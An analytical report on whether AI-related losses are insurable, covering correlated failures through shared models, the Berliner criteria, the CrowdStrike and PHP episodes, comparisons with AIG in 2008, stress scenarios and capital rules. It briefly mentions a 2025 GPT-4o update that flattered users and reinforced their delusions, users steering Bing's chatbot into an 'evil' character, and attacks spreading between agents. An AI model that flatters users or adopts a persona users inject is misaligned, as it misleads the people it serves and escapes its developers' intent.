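AI companies also use contracts to leave much of the risk with their customers. The main exception is intellectual property, where they promise to cover customers' losses from lawsuits. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. If a customer pays $200,000 a year and a faulty model costs it $20 million, it can recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI and has to bear the other $19.8 million or claim on its own insurance. A fault at one AI company can therefore lead to claims on insurers that have never sold that company a policy.

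### Why the losses could come together

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dominate the supply of AI models to businesses. Trout and colleagues put their combined share above 80%, but call this a share of deployments in one passage and a share of the market for access to models in another. If it is a market share, it leaves out companies that run freely available models on their own computers, so the three may account for less than 80% of the AI systems in use.

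They are not the only shared cause. Trout and colleagues describe several more, along with some things that limit the damage.

| Shared cause | How it could produce many losses | What has limited the damage |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | A faulty update reaches every product built on the model | Providers offer several models, and most developers keep a rival's model as a backup |
| Cloud service | An outage stops AI systems at one of the three companies that supply about 60% of cloud services | The big cloud companies have a good record of recovering from problems |
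| Business software | A flaw in one tool affects every customer that uses it | Security researchers have found most known flaws before anyone exploited them widely |
| Common vulnerability | One attack works on nearly all AI models, or spreads from agent to agent | Only demonstrations so far, and developers release fixes quickly |
| Interacting agents | Agents react to one another and make a problem worse, as trading programs can in a market crash | No such episode has lasted long or caused catastrophic losses |

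Court rulings are another shared cause of losses. If an appeals court ruled that companies were liable for their AI systems' false statements, thousands of unrelated businesses could face claims without anything going wrong with the technology. Unexpected changes in liability law contributed to a crisis in American liability insurance in the 1980s.

The three companies compete and build different models, so their high market share does not mean that everything fails together. Suppose an insurer has 3,000 customers, and 800 of them use the same provider's models. If a bad update gives one in twenty of those 800 a $2 million claim, the insurer faces 40 claims and an $80 million bill. This is much less than if all 3,000 had claimed, but it could still seriously hurt an insurer that expected the claims to come separately. As with AIG's mortgage deals, even a modest correlation limits how much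 an insurer can reduce its risk by selling more policies.

Backup models help most with outages, which a company notices immediately. They help less if the main model gives plausible but wrong answers, because the company may not realise it should switch. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable and reversed the change about a week later, after the model turned out to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. Many users could see that something was wrong, but an error in how a model assessed loan applications might go undetected for months.

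AI agents that influence one another are the least understood source of correlation. In early 2023 users persuaded Microsoft's Bing chatbot to adopt an "evil" character and posted the results online. The chatbot found these posts in its web searches, which made the character easier to bring out again. This did little harm, but similar feedback between agents that move money could be costly. Trout and colleagues think that at most fifty people in the world study such failures full-time.

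A flaw in shared software can affect thousands of companies, as in the CrowdStrike outage. CSIS cites that outage, but argues that AI losses can spread much further than cyber losses because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others that use the same software. This argument overstates the difference between the two risks, and an outage at an AI company would also be a fairly familiar kind of cyber loss, as Laux and colleagues acknowledge.

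The more important difference is that a faulty model could cause medical malpractice, employment and product liability claims as well as cyber claims. An insurer may manage these in separate departments and miss the connection, as AIG did with its swaps and securities lending. The claims could also come from many countries at once, as the broker Gallagher Re warns in a report covered in Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. A reinsurer can balance Florida hurricanes against Japanese earthquakes, but that helps little if customers in both places use the same model.

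### How AI does on the Berliner criteria

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published in 1982. According to CSIS, the Geneva Association applied these criteria to generative AI in 2025 and found that it failed three, had significant problems with five and passed one.

| Criterion | What insurers need | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
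| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Attackers cause some losses deliberately |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer can survive the worst case | One fault could affect thousands of customers |
| Average loss | The cost of a typical claim is predictable | Known losses vary enormously |
| Loss frequency | Past claims show how often losses happen | The record is short, and AI changes within months |
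| Information | The insurer can learn what the customer knows about the risk | The customer knows much more about how it uses AI |
| Premium | Customers can afford a price that covers the risk | Smaller businesses may not be able to pay |
| Cover limits | The limits suit both sides | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Society accepts insurance of the risk | Harmful or biased output raises ethical concerns |
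| Legality | The law allows the cover | The rules are still changing |

CSIS lists the three failures as maximum possible loss, average loss and information in its detailed discussion, but its summary lists loss frequency instead of average loss. Either way, insurers have too little data to set a reliable price.

The argument about maximum possible loss is the most convincing because it follows from the shared causes described above. An insurer can cap what it pays each customer, but to estimate its total loss it also needs to know how many customers one fault could affect.

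The case on average loss is weaker. CSIS cites losses from 812 Canadian dollars, for an airline chatbot's false promise of a refund, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, and attributes them all to AI systems that confidently produce false content. But the settlement was about pirated books used to train a model, and another of its examples, a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, was a fraud in which criminals used fake video of the firm's executives. These are different risks that need different policies, and grouping them can make losses look unpredictable.

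Poor information causes two problems for insurers. The first is adverse selection, in which companies with the riskiest AI systems are the keenest to buy cover. Suppose half of an insurer's applicants have expected losses of $10,000 a year and half have $50,000, but the insurer cannot tell them apart. If it charges the average of $30,000, many of the safer companies will not buy. It is left with mostly risky customers and has to charge nearly $50,000. The second problem is moral hazard, in which companies may take less care once they have insurance. CSIS considers poor information the most important failure because insurers could price the other risks more easily if they could verify how customers used AI.

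Insurers can cover a risk that fails some of these criteria. Hurricanes damage many houses at once, but insurers still cover them with the help of limits, reinsurance and decades of weather records. Munich Re can insure one AI system's accuracy because it tests the system first. The criteria are a much more serious obstacle to insuring everything that a widely used model might do.

### What the loss estimates assume

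Hurricane insurers use catastrophe models to estimate, for example, the loss they should expect to exceed only once in 250 years. AI insurers have no comparable models. In 2026 Trout and colleagues called on modelling firms and public authorities to start developing formal AI scenarios with estimated losses. CyberCube's six families of AI events are an early step, since a modeller must define an event before estimating its cost.

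Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than about $50 billion, and almost none for larger ones. For comparison, they put American losses from the 11 September attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 prices and from COVID-19 at about $20 trillion. The $50 billion threshold reflects their judgement about what the market could bear, not how likely an AI catastrophe is.

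They also suggest that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years. This assumes the disaster triggers a wider slowdown, for instance because insurers suddenly withdraw cover, businesses stop adopting AI, regulators react strongly and investors pull out. Indirect losses make up nearly all of the total, so the figure depends mainly on how people respond.

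Swiss Re similarly says that an extreme accumulation of cyber losses would by definition exceed what the private sector can carry (Hinton, 2026). This definition doesn't specify how large the losses would have to be to count as extreme.

Insurers' potential losses from AI are hard to estimate reliably. Suppose a faulty AI model affects 100,000 insured businesses. Insurers would pay $500 million if 1% of those businesses each had an insured loss of $500,000, but $50 billion if 20% each had an insured loss of $2.5 million. Neither case is obviously absurd, and no comparable event has happened that would help insurers choose between them.

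Contract wording adds uncertainty. Suppose one company's AI system makes the same mistake with 1,000 clients and costs each of them $50,000. The company's policy pays up to $5 million per loss and has no annual cap. The insurer pays $5 million if a court treats the mistake as one loss, but $50 million if it treats the claims as 1,000 separate losses. Insurers fought over the same question after the 11 September attacks, when billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers counted as one event or two.

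### CrowdStrike and PHP

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. The failure involved conventional software and no attacker, but an AI company could send out a bad update in much the same way.

Trout and colleagues cite estimates of American losses in the tens of billions of dollars. Insurers paid for only a small part of the damage. The monitoring firm Parametrix estimated soon afterwards that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had lost $5.4 billion directly, and that insurance would cover 10–20% of it, about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. CyberCube put cyber insurers' worldwide losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion. Even if American losses were only $10 billion, the top of CyberCube's range would be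 15% of that.

The insured share was low because many companies had policies with deductibles and low coverage limits. Cyber policies also commonly exclude the first several hours of an outage. These terms protected insurers from a very large correlated loss, but they left customers to pay most of it.

An AI failure could leave insurers with a larger share of the losses. If a model gave bad advice for months, the resulting lawsuits would fall under liability policies, where a waiting period of a few hours would not protect insurers. Claims could also arrive for years, so insurers would not know the total soon after the event.

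Flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, nearly caused a different kind of accumulation in October 2026. The Next Web reported that PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October for two critical flaws, which researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before websites could install the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget.

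By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable test servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK. An insurer with 10,000 business customers might have had thousands exposed to the same flaws and still received few or no claims, so counting the customers that share a technology can greatly overstate the likely loss. Relying on a similar outcome next time would be risky, because the typical time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026, according to Gallagher Re findings cited by CSIS.

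The flaws also show how hard it is to separate AI risk from other risks. They were in ordinary software, so any claims would mostly have fallen under cyber policies, even at an insurer that had excluded generative AI from its general liability cover. If an insurer had added a similar exclusion to its cyber policies, a court might have had to decide whether a loss "arises out of" AI when AI only helped someone find the flaw.

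## Could an insurer of AI risk fail as AIG did?

An insurer of AI risk could lose all its capital through one faulty model, because thousands of its customers may depend on that model. But it would probably take years to fail, whereas AIG ran out of cash within days. Liability insurers pay after someone is harmed, often after a long lawsuit, and they do not normally hand over collateral in the meantime.

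### How closely the cases match

| Feature | AIG in 2008 | Insurer of AI risk in late 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | American house prices | A model, cloud service or court ruling that affects many customers | Close |
| One-way exposure | AIGFP earned small fees, could lose billions and bought almost no protection | Premiums are small compared with limits, but insurers can buy reinsurance | Fairly close |
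| Loss data | Little history of large-scale subprime lending | A short record, and the technology changes within months | Close |
| Payment trigger | A fall in a security's price, or a downgrade of AIG | Harm, followed by a claim and often a lawsuit | Different |
| Limit per contract | About $670 million on average for the multi-sector swaps | Usually $50 million or less if the policy names AI | Different |
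| Leverage | Real estate exposure of almost four times equity | Depends on total limits, including silent coverage that the insurer may not have counted | Uncertain |
| Funding | Partly commercial paper and one-month securities loans | Mostly premiums that customers have already paid | Different |
| Links to banks | Banks bought the swaps and borrowed the bonds | Mostly indirect, through loans to insured businesses | Weaker |

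AIG's mortgage deals looked separate until house prices fell across the country. Similarly, an AI insurer might cover hospitals, retailers and law firms that have nothing in common except the model they use. However, an AI company can withdraw a bad update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o after about a week, while nobody could reverse the fall in house prices. Trout and colleagues add that developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, so losses from a hidden flaw have less time to accumulate than those from, say, a toxic chemical. Replacing a flawed model helps less if it has already caused harm that people can sue over.

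AI insurers lack data, as AIG did, but they have responded differently. AIGFP's model gave it 99.85% confidence in each deal, and it sold $78 billion of protection. AI insurers mostly know they are guessing. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in 2025, it noted that most answers reflected "views and opinions rather than data", as CSIS reports. Insurers have kept their limits low partly for this reason. That caution may fade after a few years without a large loss, even though a clean record is weak evidence about a risk that produces its losses all at once.

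An insurer of AI risk can also gain at most the premium but lose much more. This is true of all insurance, but it becomes dangerous when a single cause triggers claims on many policies and the insurer has too little capital to pay them all at once.

### A hypothetical stress

Suppose an insurer has $10 billion of investments and owes $5 billion on other business, which leaves $5 billion of capital. It has also sold 2,000 policies that cover AI losses, each with a $10 million limit. 800 of these customers depend on the same AI company. A faulty model leads half of those 800 to claim their full limits, which costs the insurer $4 billion. Its investments also fall by 10%, or $1 billion, and the two losses together wipe out its capital.

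These policies have total limits of $20 billion, or four times the insurer's capital. AIG's real estate exposure was also about four times its equity.

The shared model makes 400 claims possible in one year. If the claims were independent, the insurer would look extremely safe. With a 2% chance of a full-limit claim on each policy, it would expect 40 claims a year and would have fewer than 65 in at least 999 years out of 1,000. Its $5 billion of capital would be more than seven times the $650 million needed to pay 65 claims.

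The table shows how much capital remains depending on what share of the 800 customers claim their full limits. It leaves out premiums, taxes and reinsurance.

| Share of the 800 that claim | Total claims | Capital left if investments hold their value | Capital left if investments fall 10% | Capital left if investments fall 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.4 billion | $4.6 billion | $3.6 billion | $2.6 billion |
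| 25% | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 50% | $4.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $0 | −$1.0 billion |
| 75% | $6.0 billion | −$1.0 billion | −$2.0 billion | −$3.0 billion |
| 100% | $8.0 billion | −$3.0 billion | −$4.0 billion | −$5.0 billion |

The claim share matters most because it is so uncertain. Raising it from 5% to 100% costs the insurer $7.6 billion. Raising the share of customers who depend on one AI company from 20% to 60%, with half of them claiming, costs $4 billion, and a 20% fall in investments costs $2 billion.

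The size of each claim is almost as important. The insurer's total bill is the number of claims multiplied by their average size, so halving either has the same effect. If the average claim were $2 million, the bill would be only $1.6 billion even if all 800 customers claimed. The insurer would still have $2.4 billion of capital after a 10% fall in its investments.

Four hundred full-limit claims would be extraordinary by past standards. They would cost a single insurer $4 billion, while CyberCube's highest estimate of cyber insurers' worldwide losses from the CrowdStrike outage was $1.5 billion. But an AI model that gave bad medical or financial advice for months could cause larger claims than a short outage.

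### Why the failure would be slower

After the stress, the insurer still has $9 billion of investments, but it owes $4 billion for the AI claims and $5 billion for its other business, so it has no capital left. If the AI lawsuits take five years to settle, it might pay about $800 million a year for them, and it would have plenty of cash to do so.

When AIG was rescued, its mortgage losses were about half of its equity at the start of 2008, but its counterparties could demand more cash than it could raise. The AI insurer has lost twice as much relative to its capital, but nobody can force it to close that week.

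State regulators would still take over the AI insurer, and might delay or reduce payments so that the first claimants did not use up the money. Policyholders would suffer, but the failure would be more like the decline of the bond insurers than AIG's collapse. Regulators would have time to work out what the insurer owed, and the insurer would not have to sell $4 billion of bonds in a few days.

Some AI cover pays faster than liability insurance. A business that loses income in an outage may expect money from its cyber insurer within months. A guarantee that an AI system will reach an agreed level of accuracy can also pay without a lawsuit. These policies give the insurer less time to raise cash, but the customer still has to show a loss.

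If an insurer sold AI protection as collateralised derivatives, it could fail through collateral calls, which were AIG's fastest route to failure. Suppose it covered the same $8 billion through swaps that pay if a particular model causes a defined level of damage. A report of a serious flaw might raise the market's estimate of the payout from 2% to 30% of the amount covered. The insurer's swaps would lose about $2.2 billion in value, and the buyers could demand that much collateral immediately. The insurer would get the collateral back if the flaw turned out to be harmless, but it could fail before then.

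The PHP flaws of October 2026 could have caused collateral calls like these, because the alarm came before anyone knew how much damage to expect. An ordinary cyber insurer could wait to find out how large the losses were.

A reinsurance contract with a rating trigger can create a similar problem. Suppose a reinsurer expects to pay $6 billion of AI claims over several years and has promised to post collateral for them if its credit rating falls below a set grade. After such a downgrade, it would have to post the $6 billion within weeks. As with AIG, news of large losses would cause the downgrade, so the reinsurer would need the cash when other firms were least willing to lend.

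### Losses at many insurers at once

An insurer may limit each policy to $10 million and still not have its exposure under control. Its customer may also have professional liability, cyber and directors' insurance, perhaps from other companies or from another department of the same insurer, and an AI failure could lead to claims on all of these policies.

Suppose each customer in the hypothetical stress also has a $10 million policy from the same insurer that doesn't mention AI. The insurer could then owe $20 million per customer, and would run out of capital if only a quarter of the 800 customers claimed in full and its investments fell by 10%. If another company had sold the second policy, that company's capital would absorb the extra loss instead.

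*Sybil Logic Bomb Cyber Catastrophe Scenario* (Ruffle, Bowman and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar event that involves no AI. Sybil is a fictional software company whose database product has about half the world market and 300,000 business customers. A malicious employee adds code to a routine update, and the code introduces small errors into customers' data. Nobody traces the problem to Sybil for 15 months, by which time the errors have spread to backups.

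The team scored, out of 5, how much claims would rise in each type of insurance. Directors' liability, general liability, product recall and trade credit insurance all scored 5, and professional liability scored 4. An insurer that had checked only its cyber policies would have missed much of this exposure. The scores reflect expert judgement about an invented event, so they are better evidence of where claims might arise than of how large those claims would be. The report also assumed that insurance would cover less than 1% of companies' direct costs, partly because few smaller companies had cyber cover in 2014.

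*Business Blackout* (2015), by Lloyd's and the same Cambridge research centre, describes a hypothetical attack on the American electricity grid that leaves 93 million people without power. Insurers would pay an estimated $21.4 billion in the mildest version and $71.1 billion in the worst. The claims would come from power companies, their suppliers, businesses with and without power, homeowners and organisers of cancelled events.

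Losses of this size would probably bankrupt some insurers without threatening all of them. The 11 September attacks cost insurers more than $30 billion, and nearly all of them could pay. Silent coverage makes the outcome harder to predict because insurers that have not counted their exposure may have taken on far more than their share of the risk. Lenders and customers would not know which insurers were in trouble, much as nobody outside AIG knew which banks were exposed to it.

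### Reinsurers as a shared point of failure

Insurers that look separate may rely on the same reinsurers. Leung and colleagues consider the concentration of AI models the clearest new problem for insurability because a fault in one model could cause losses at many reinsurance customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could handle a very large loss at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

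Suppose ten insurers identical to the one in the stress scenario all buy reinsurance from the same company. Each pays the first $1 billion of AI claims, and the reinsurer pays the next $3 billion. When the model fails, each insurer has $4 billion of claims, so the reinsurer owes $30 billion.

If the reinsurer pays in full, each insurer finishes with $3 billion of capital after the fall in its investments. If the reinsurer can pay only a third, each insurer has to cover another $2 billion and finishes with $1 billion, so all ten still survive.

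But the insurers may have sold more policies because they had reinsurance. Suppose each sold twice as many and bought enough reinsurance to cover the extra claims. Each now has $8 billion of claims and expects $7 billion from the reinsurer. If the reinsurer pays a third of that, each insurer's capital falls to about −$1.7 billion, and all ten fail. Heinrich and colleagues found the same trade-off on a smaller scale in their simulation.

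Reinsurance therefore helps most when the reinsurer limits its total exposure to each AI company. It would struggle to do this if the insurers it covers did not know which models their policyholders used. A reinsurer could also pass the risk to other reinsurers, but if those reinsurers passed it to one another, that might start a spiral like the one at Lloyd's.

Contagion through reinsurance is more plausible than a direct run on an AI insurer. But it could still be slow, because the reinsurer would pay the insurers as they settled claims. A rating trigger would speed it up.

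### Investing in the companies you insure

The stress assumes that the insurer's investments lose value as the claims arrive. Something similar happened to AIG, whose life insurers invested cash from securities lending in mortgage securities while AIGFP insured mortgage CDOs. An insurer could repeat this by covering AI losses while lending to AI companies or data centre owners.

A serious AI failure could then cost the insurer money in three ways: its customers would claim, its loans would lose value, and it might recover little from the AI company responsible. An insurer that pays a claim can often sue whoever caused the loss, but AI companies' contracts usually cap what they owe, and a bankrupt company could not pay much.

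Trout and colleagues warn that even insurers with no direct AI exposure could suffer investment losses in an AI crash, but they do not estimate how much AI debt insurers own. They note that the leading AI-related companies had produced roughly three-quarters of the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since ChatGPT's launch in 2022. That shows AI's importance to share prices, but insurers hold mostly bonds.

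If AI company and data-centre debt made up 5% of the insurer's $10 billion portfolio and lost 40% of its value, the insurer would lose $200 million. It would lose the $1 billion assumed in the stress if such debt made up a quarter of the portfolio. Very few insurers are likely to hold that much, so a 10% fall in the portfolio would normally require other investments to fall as well.

A single AI accident would have to be enormous to do that. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Impacts of Severe Natural Catastrophes on Financial Markets* (2020) found that significant market falls were associated with disasters whose direct and indirect losses exceeded $1 trillion. Ruffle and colleagues estimated that their software disaster would cost the world economy between $4.5 trillion and $15 trillion, but would reduce the long-term performance of a cautious portfolio, mostly bonds, by 3% to 8%.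 The 10% fall in the stress is harsher than their worst case.

An AI investment bust could cause the same fall without any accident. If investors decided that AI companies had borrowed and spent too much, the insurer would lose money on its investments but might have few AI claims. Some shareholders would sue the companies' directors, though, leading to claims under directors' liability policies.

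The two exposures may also belong to different insurers. Life insurers own much of the long-term private debt, while property and casualty insurers sell most of the policies that would cover AI accidents. The danger is greatest in a group that has both exposures and does not add them together, as AIG failed to do with its own exposures.

### Could $100 billion of damage cost trillions?

Trout and colleagues argue that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years. If "several trillion" means at least $2 trillion, the total loss would be at least 20 times the direct damage. They support the figure with the two Cambridge scenarios, on software and the electricity grid, and compare the possible reaction with the one that followed the 11 September attacks.

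These cases, together with their estimates for COVID-19, give much lower ratios.

| Event | Direct loss | Total loss to the US | Total ÷ direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid attack, mildest version | $60.9 billion of lost business revenue | $243 billion | 4.0 |
| Grid attack, middle version | $130.2 billion of lost business revenue | $544 billion | 4.2 |
| Grid attack, worst version | $222.8 billion of lost business revenue | $1,024 billion | 4.6 |
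| 11 September attacks | $56 billion in lives and property | About $150 billion | 2.7 |
| COVID-19 | More than $10 trillion in health losses | About $20 trillion | Under 2 |

The direct losses are not strictly comparable, because lost revenue differs from destroyed property. The ratio might also have been higher without government help after 11 September. Even so, applying the ratio to $100 billion of direct losses in the grid scenario would give a total of about $400 billion.

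The software scenario's losses reach the trillions, but they are worldwide. A later scenario from Lloyd's and Cambridge gives an idea of the American share. In that scenario, an attack on a major payments system could cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years, of which the United States would lose $1.1 trillion, or 31% (Carrier Management, 2023). At the same share, the United States would lose $1.4 trillion in the mildest version of the software scenario.

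Most of that loss comes from what Ruffle and colleagues call an "information malaise", in which people stop trusting computers. They fed assumed shocks to productivity, confidence and consumption into a model of the world economy to estimate what a loss of trust might cost if it happened. They call the result a stress test, not a prediction.

A similar loss of trust in AI could be expensive because AI investment has become important to growth. Trout and colleagues cite some estimates that it contributed more than 1 percentage point of American growth in 2025. Suppose a disaster removed 1 point of growth in each of the next five years. The $30 trillion economy would be 1% smaller than expected in the first year, 2% in the second and 5% in the fifth. The total shortfall over the five years would be about $4.5 trillion. If growth was 1 point lower for only the first year, the shortfall over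 the same period would be about $1.5 trillion.

Both figures are probably too high, because some of the money and workers would move to other industries. But they show that a loss of several trillion dollars is possible if a disaster ends the AI boom for years, and the $100 billion of direct damage would be a small part of that total. An accident with $5 billion of direct damage could be just as harmful if it frightened people as much, while one with $200 billion could be much less harmful if people kept using AI.

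Insurers' contribution is even harder to measure. In the grid and software scenarios, the losses come mainly from lower output, trade, spending and confidence, and would occur even if insurers did not withdraw. Trillions in losses from an AI disaster would therefore not be evidence that insurers had caused the damage, though they might make it worse by refusing to renew cover.

### What happens if insurers withdraw

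Insurers could withdraw AI cover after a disaster even if they remained solvent, as they did with terrorism cover after 2001. Many business customers refuse to hire a supplier without suitable insurance, and many bank loans require it. A company that lost its AI cover might have to stop using AI for some work, find a new lender or renegotiate its contracts.

CSIS argues that many businesses are effectively prohibited from doing anything they cannot insure. Its most recent example is the Strait of Hormuz, where insurers withdrew war-risk cover on 5 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, and the risk then became too expensive for shipowners. But Iran was also attacking ships with missiles, drones and mines, so many owners would have stayed away even with insurance.

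In 2012, the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports required this insurance, and Iran's exports dropped sharply. The sanctions worked because ports checked for one standard type of cover. But few customers can check whether a supplier has insurance for every way it uses AI.

Businesses have also adopted AI without waiting for clear insurance cover. The opinion article *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 88% of organisations reported regular AI use in at least one business function. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept operating with far less insurance than they might need. However, many businesses may be relying on silent coverage and could become more careful if insurers removed it.

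Trout and colleagues cite an estimate by AIUC, which sells AI cover, that a growing insurance gap could cost the United States about $200 billion of GDP over a decade. AIUC started with an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise American output by up to 5.4% over ten years, then lowered the country's score for how prepared its institutions were. The $200 billion is about a tenth of the total gain, roughly $2 trillion on AIUC's assumptions. AIUC calculated the cost of being less prepared, but not how much of that cost would be due to the insurance gap.

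The harm from withdrawal probably depends on how suddenly it happens and which businesses it affects. A marketing firm could go back to writing its own copy, but a hospital that had rebuilt its scheduling and diagnosis around AI would find it much harder to stop and might carry on without insurance. That would keep the economy running but leave patients less likely to be compensated.

### When limits protect the insurer, and who pays instead

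Small limits on each customer's claims make contagion among insurers unlikely if they also keep the total small. In the stress scenario, the insurer would have $4 billion of capital after its investments fell. If only 300 customers depended on any one AI company and each could claim at most $10 million, a failure at that company would cost the insurer at most $3 billion and leave it with at least $1 billion of capital. The insurer could pay all 300 claims, so it would not need to estimate what share of customers would claim.

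That result holds only if the insurer has counted its silent coverage and knows which customers use the same model. Courts must also uphold any exclusions it relies on. If it depends on reinsurance, the reinsurer must be able to pay after the same event. Even then, the insurer could run short of cash if it had agreed to post collateral or borrowed short-term.

Most explicit AI policies seem unlikely to make an insurer fail as AIG did, because their limits are low and they often exclude failures at the AI company. The risk from older policies that don't mention AI is less certain. An insurer that sells cautious AI policies can still have much larger exposure elsewhere.

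But limits and exclusions do not reduce the damage. Suppose each of the 400 customers that claim in the stress scenario loses $60 million. Each has a $10 million policy and pays the AI company $200,000 a year under a contract that caps the company's liability at one year's fees.

| Who pays | Per customer | Total for 400 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $10 million | $4.0 billion |
| AI company | $0.2 million | $0.08 billion |
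| The customer, or the people it harmed | $49.8 million | $19.92 billion |

The insurer pays about a sixth of the loss. If its policies exclude AI and the courts uphold the exclusion, it pays nothing, and customers and victims bear almost all of the $24 billion. Phillips warns that a broad exclusion could let an insurer refuse a claim because someone had used an AI tool, even if human error was the main cause.

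A large company may survive a $50 million loss, but many smaller ones would fail. CSIS notes that businesses that use AI may also pass the risk on to their own customers. Small businesses have little power to negotiate, and consumers usually have no contract with the AI company. The same paper cites a finding by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, that small and medium-sized UK businesses bear liability that larger companies refuse to accept.

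If a business goes bankrupt, its workers lose their jobs, banks that lent to it lose money, and people with claims against it may receive only part of what it owes them. A large enough AI failure could therefore harm banks by bankrupting hundreds of their borrowers, even if every insurer remained solvent. The government might then have to help the victims or the businesses without having collected any premiums for taking the risk.

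## How could catastrophic AI cover be built so that the insurer survives?

An insurer can survive an AI catastrophe by selling almost no cover against one, and most insurers that name AI in their policies now do roughly that. Selling a lot of cover and still being able to pay claims is much harder. Trout and colleagues think that ordinary insurers could offer large companies billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if the industry cooperates, but that the worst losses will need special arrangements. Leung and colleagues suggest judging each arrangement by which obstacle to insurance it removes.

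### Capital for a one-in-200-year loss

The usual safeguard is a capital requirement like the international one-in-200 standard, under which an insurer must be able to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years, but AIGFP faced no such requirement.

The rule works well when insurers know how often large losses happen. For AI they have to guess, and a small change in the guess can matter a lot. Take the insurer in the earlier stress scenario, which has 2,000 policies, each with a $10 million limit and a 2% chance per year of an ordinary claim. Suppose there is also a small chance each year that a faulty model causes 400 extra claims at once.

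| Annual chance of the model failure | Capital needed to survive 99.5% of years | Average loss in the worst 0.5% of years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.6 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 1 in 250 | $0.6 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 1 in 150 | $4.4 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 1 in 50 | $4.4 billion | $4.5 billion |

If the model fails once in 250 years, the failure is too rare to count under the one-in-200 rule, so the insurer can meet the rule with $0.6 billion of capital. It would then be about $3.8 billion short when the model failed. If the model fails once in 150 years, the insurer needs seven times as much capital to meet the rule.

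An insurer could not tell these two cases apart from any realistic record. It would have a 96% chance of ten years without a failure in the first case and a 94% chance in the second. It would need about 600 years without a failure to be 95% confident, from that record alone, that the annual chance of failure is below one in 200.

A regulator could instead use expected shortfall, shown in the last column. It accounts for how bad the worst years are, so it has no sudden jump. But it still ranges from $1.4 billion to $4.5 billion, depending on a probability that nobody knows.

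Insurers have sometimes estimated rare risks well with little data. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026) reports that by the 1970s nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per reactor per year. This was the right order of magnitude, while a government report had estimated 1 in 20,000. An estimate with that accuracy may be enough to set a premium, which the insurer can raise later, but it isn't enough to set capital under a one-in-200 rule, because a twofold error in the estimate can change the required capital sevenfold.

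### A limit on exposure to each AI company

An insurer can avoid estimating the probability by capping the total policy limits of customers that depend on any one AI company, as in the earlier example of a $3 billion maximum loss. AIG had no such cap on its exposure to housing.

How well the cap works depends on how much the insurer knows about its customers' use of AI. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers get usage data directly from AI companies. According to Trout, cyber insurers already have similar partnerships with cloud companies and scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire. Even so, a customer may not know which model runs inside the software it buys.

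A cap on exposure to each AI company also doesn't limit the insurer's combined loss from an attack that works on all of their models. An insurer with $3 billion of exposure to each of three companies could lose $9 billion, almost twice its $5 billion of capital. It would need a second cap on its total AI exposure, and would have to turn away more customers.

### Compulsory disaster scenarios

Every year, as part of the federal terrorism insurance programme, the US Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical terrorist attack. This exercise, known as the data call, has been compulsory since 2017, except for insurers with less than $10 million of premiums in the relevant types of insurance. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI.

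In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia. At about the same time, a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider, which takes up to a week to recover. The Treasury supplies the exact coordinates of the crash. Each insurer estimates its total losses and how much of them it and the government would each pay. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants produced losses of more than $240 billion.

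The exercise is cheap, since the whole terrorism programme costs $4–7 million a year to run. It also reaches far more insurers than voluntary exercises do. More than 700 companies took part in 2017 by one estimate, compared with 57 underwriting firms in a Lloyd's exercise in 2023.

A mandatory stress test could have made AIG's managers calculate how much the fall in house prices they had dismissed would cost the company, counting its swaps and securities lending together. But someone in government would have had to choose that scenario in 2006, and the test would have had to measure AIG's need for cash as well as its losses.

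The main difficulty for AI is that insurers know where their customers' buildings are but not which models their customers use. The first AI data call might mainly show that insurers could not answer it, which would still be worth knowing. The Treasury also receives only anonymous totals, so an insurer would learn that its own position was dangerous, but the Treasury would not know which insurer it was.

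Carpenter and colleagues accept that AI disasters may be much larger and less predictable than terrorist attacks. They argue that the loss estimates would still be useful, because a cyberattack or an engineered disease does similar damage whether or not AI helped cause it.

### Catastrophe bonds

AIGFP set no money aside for its swaps. With a catastrophe bond, investors pay in the full amount before the cover begins.

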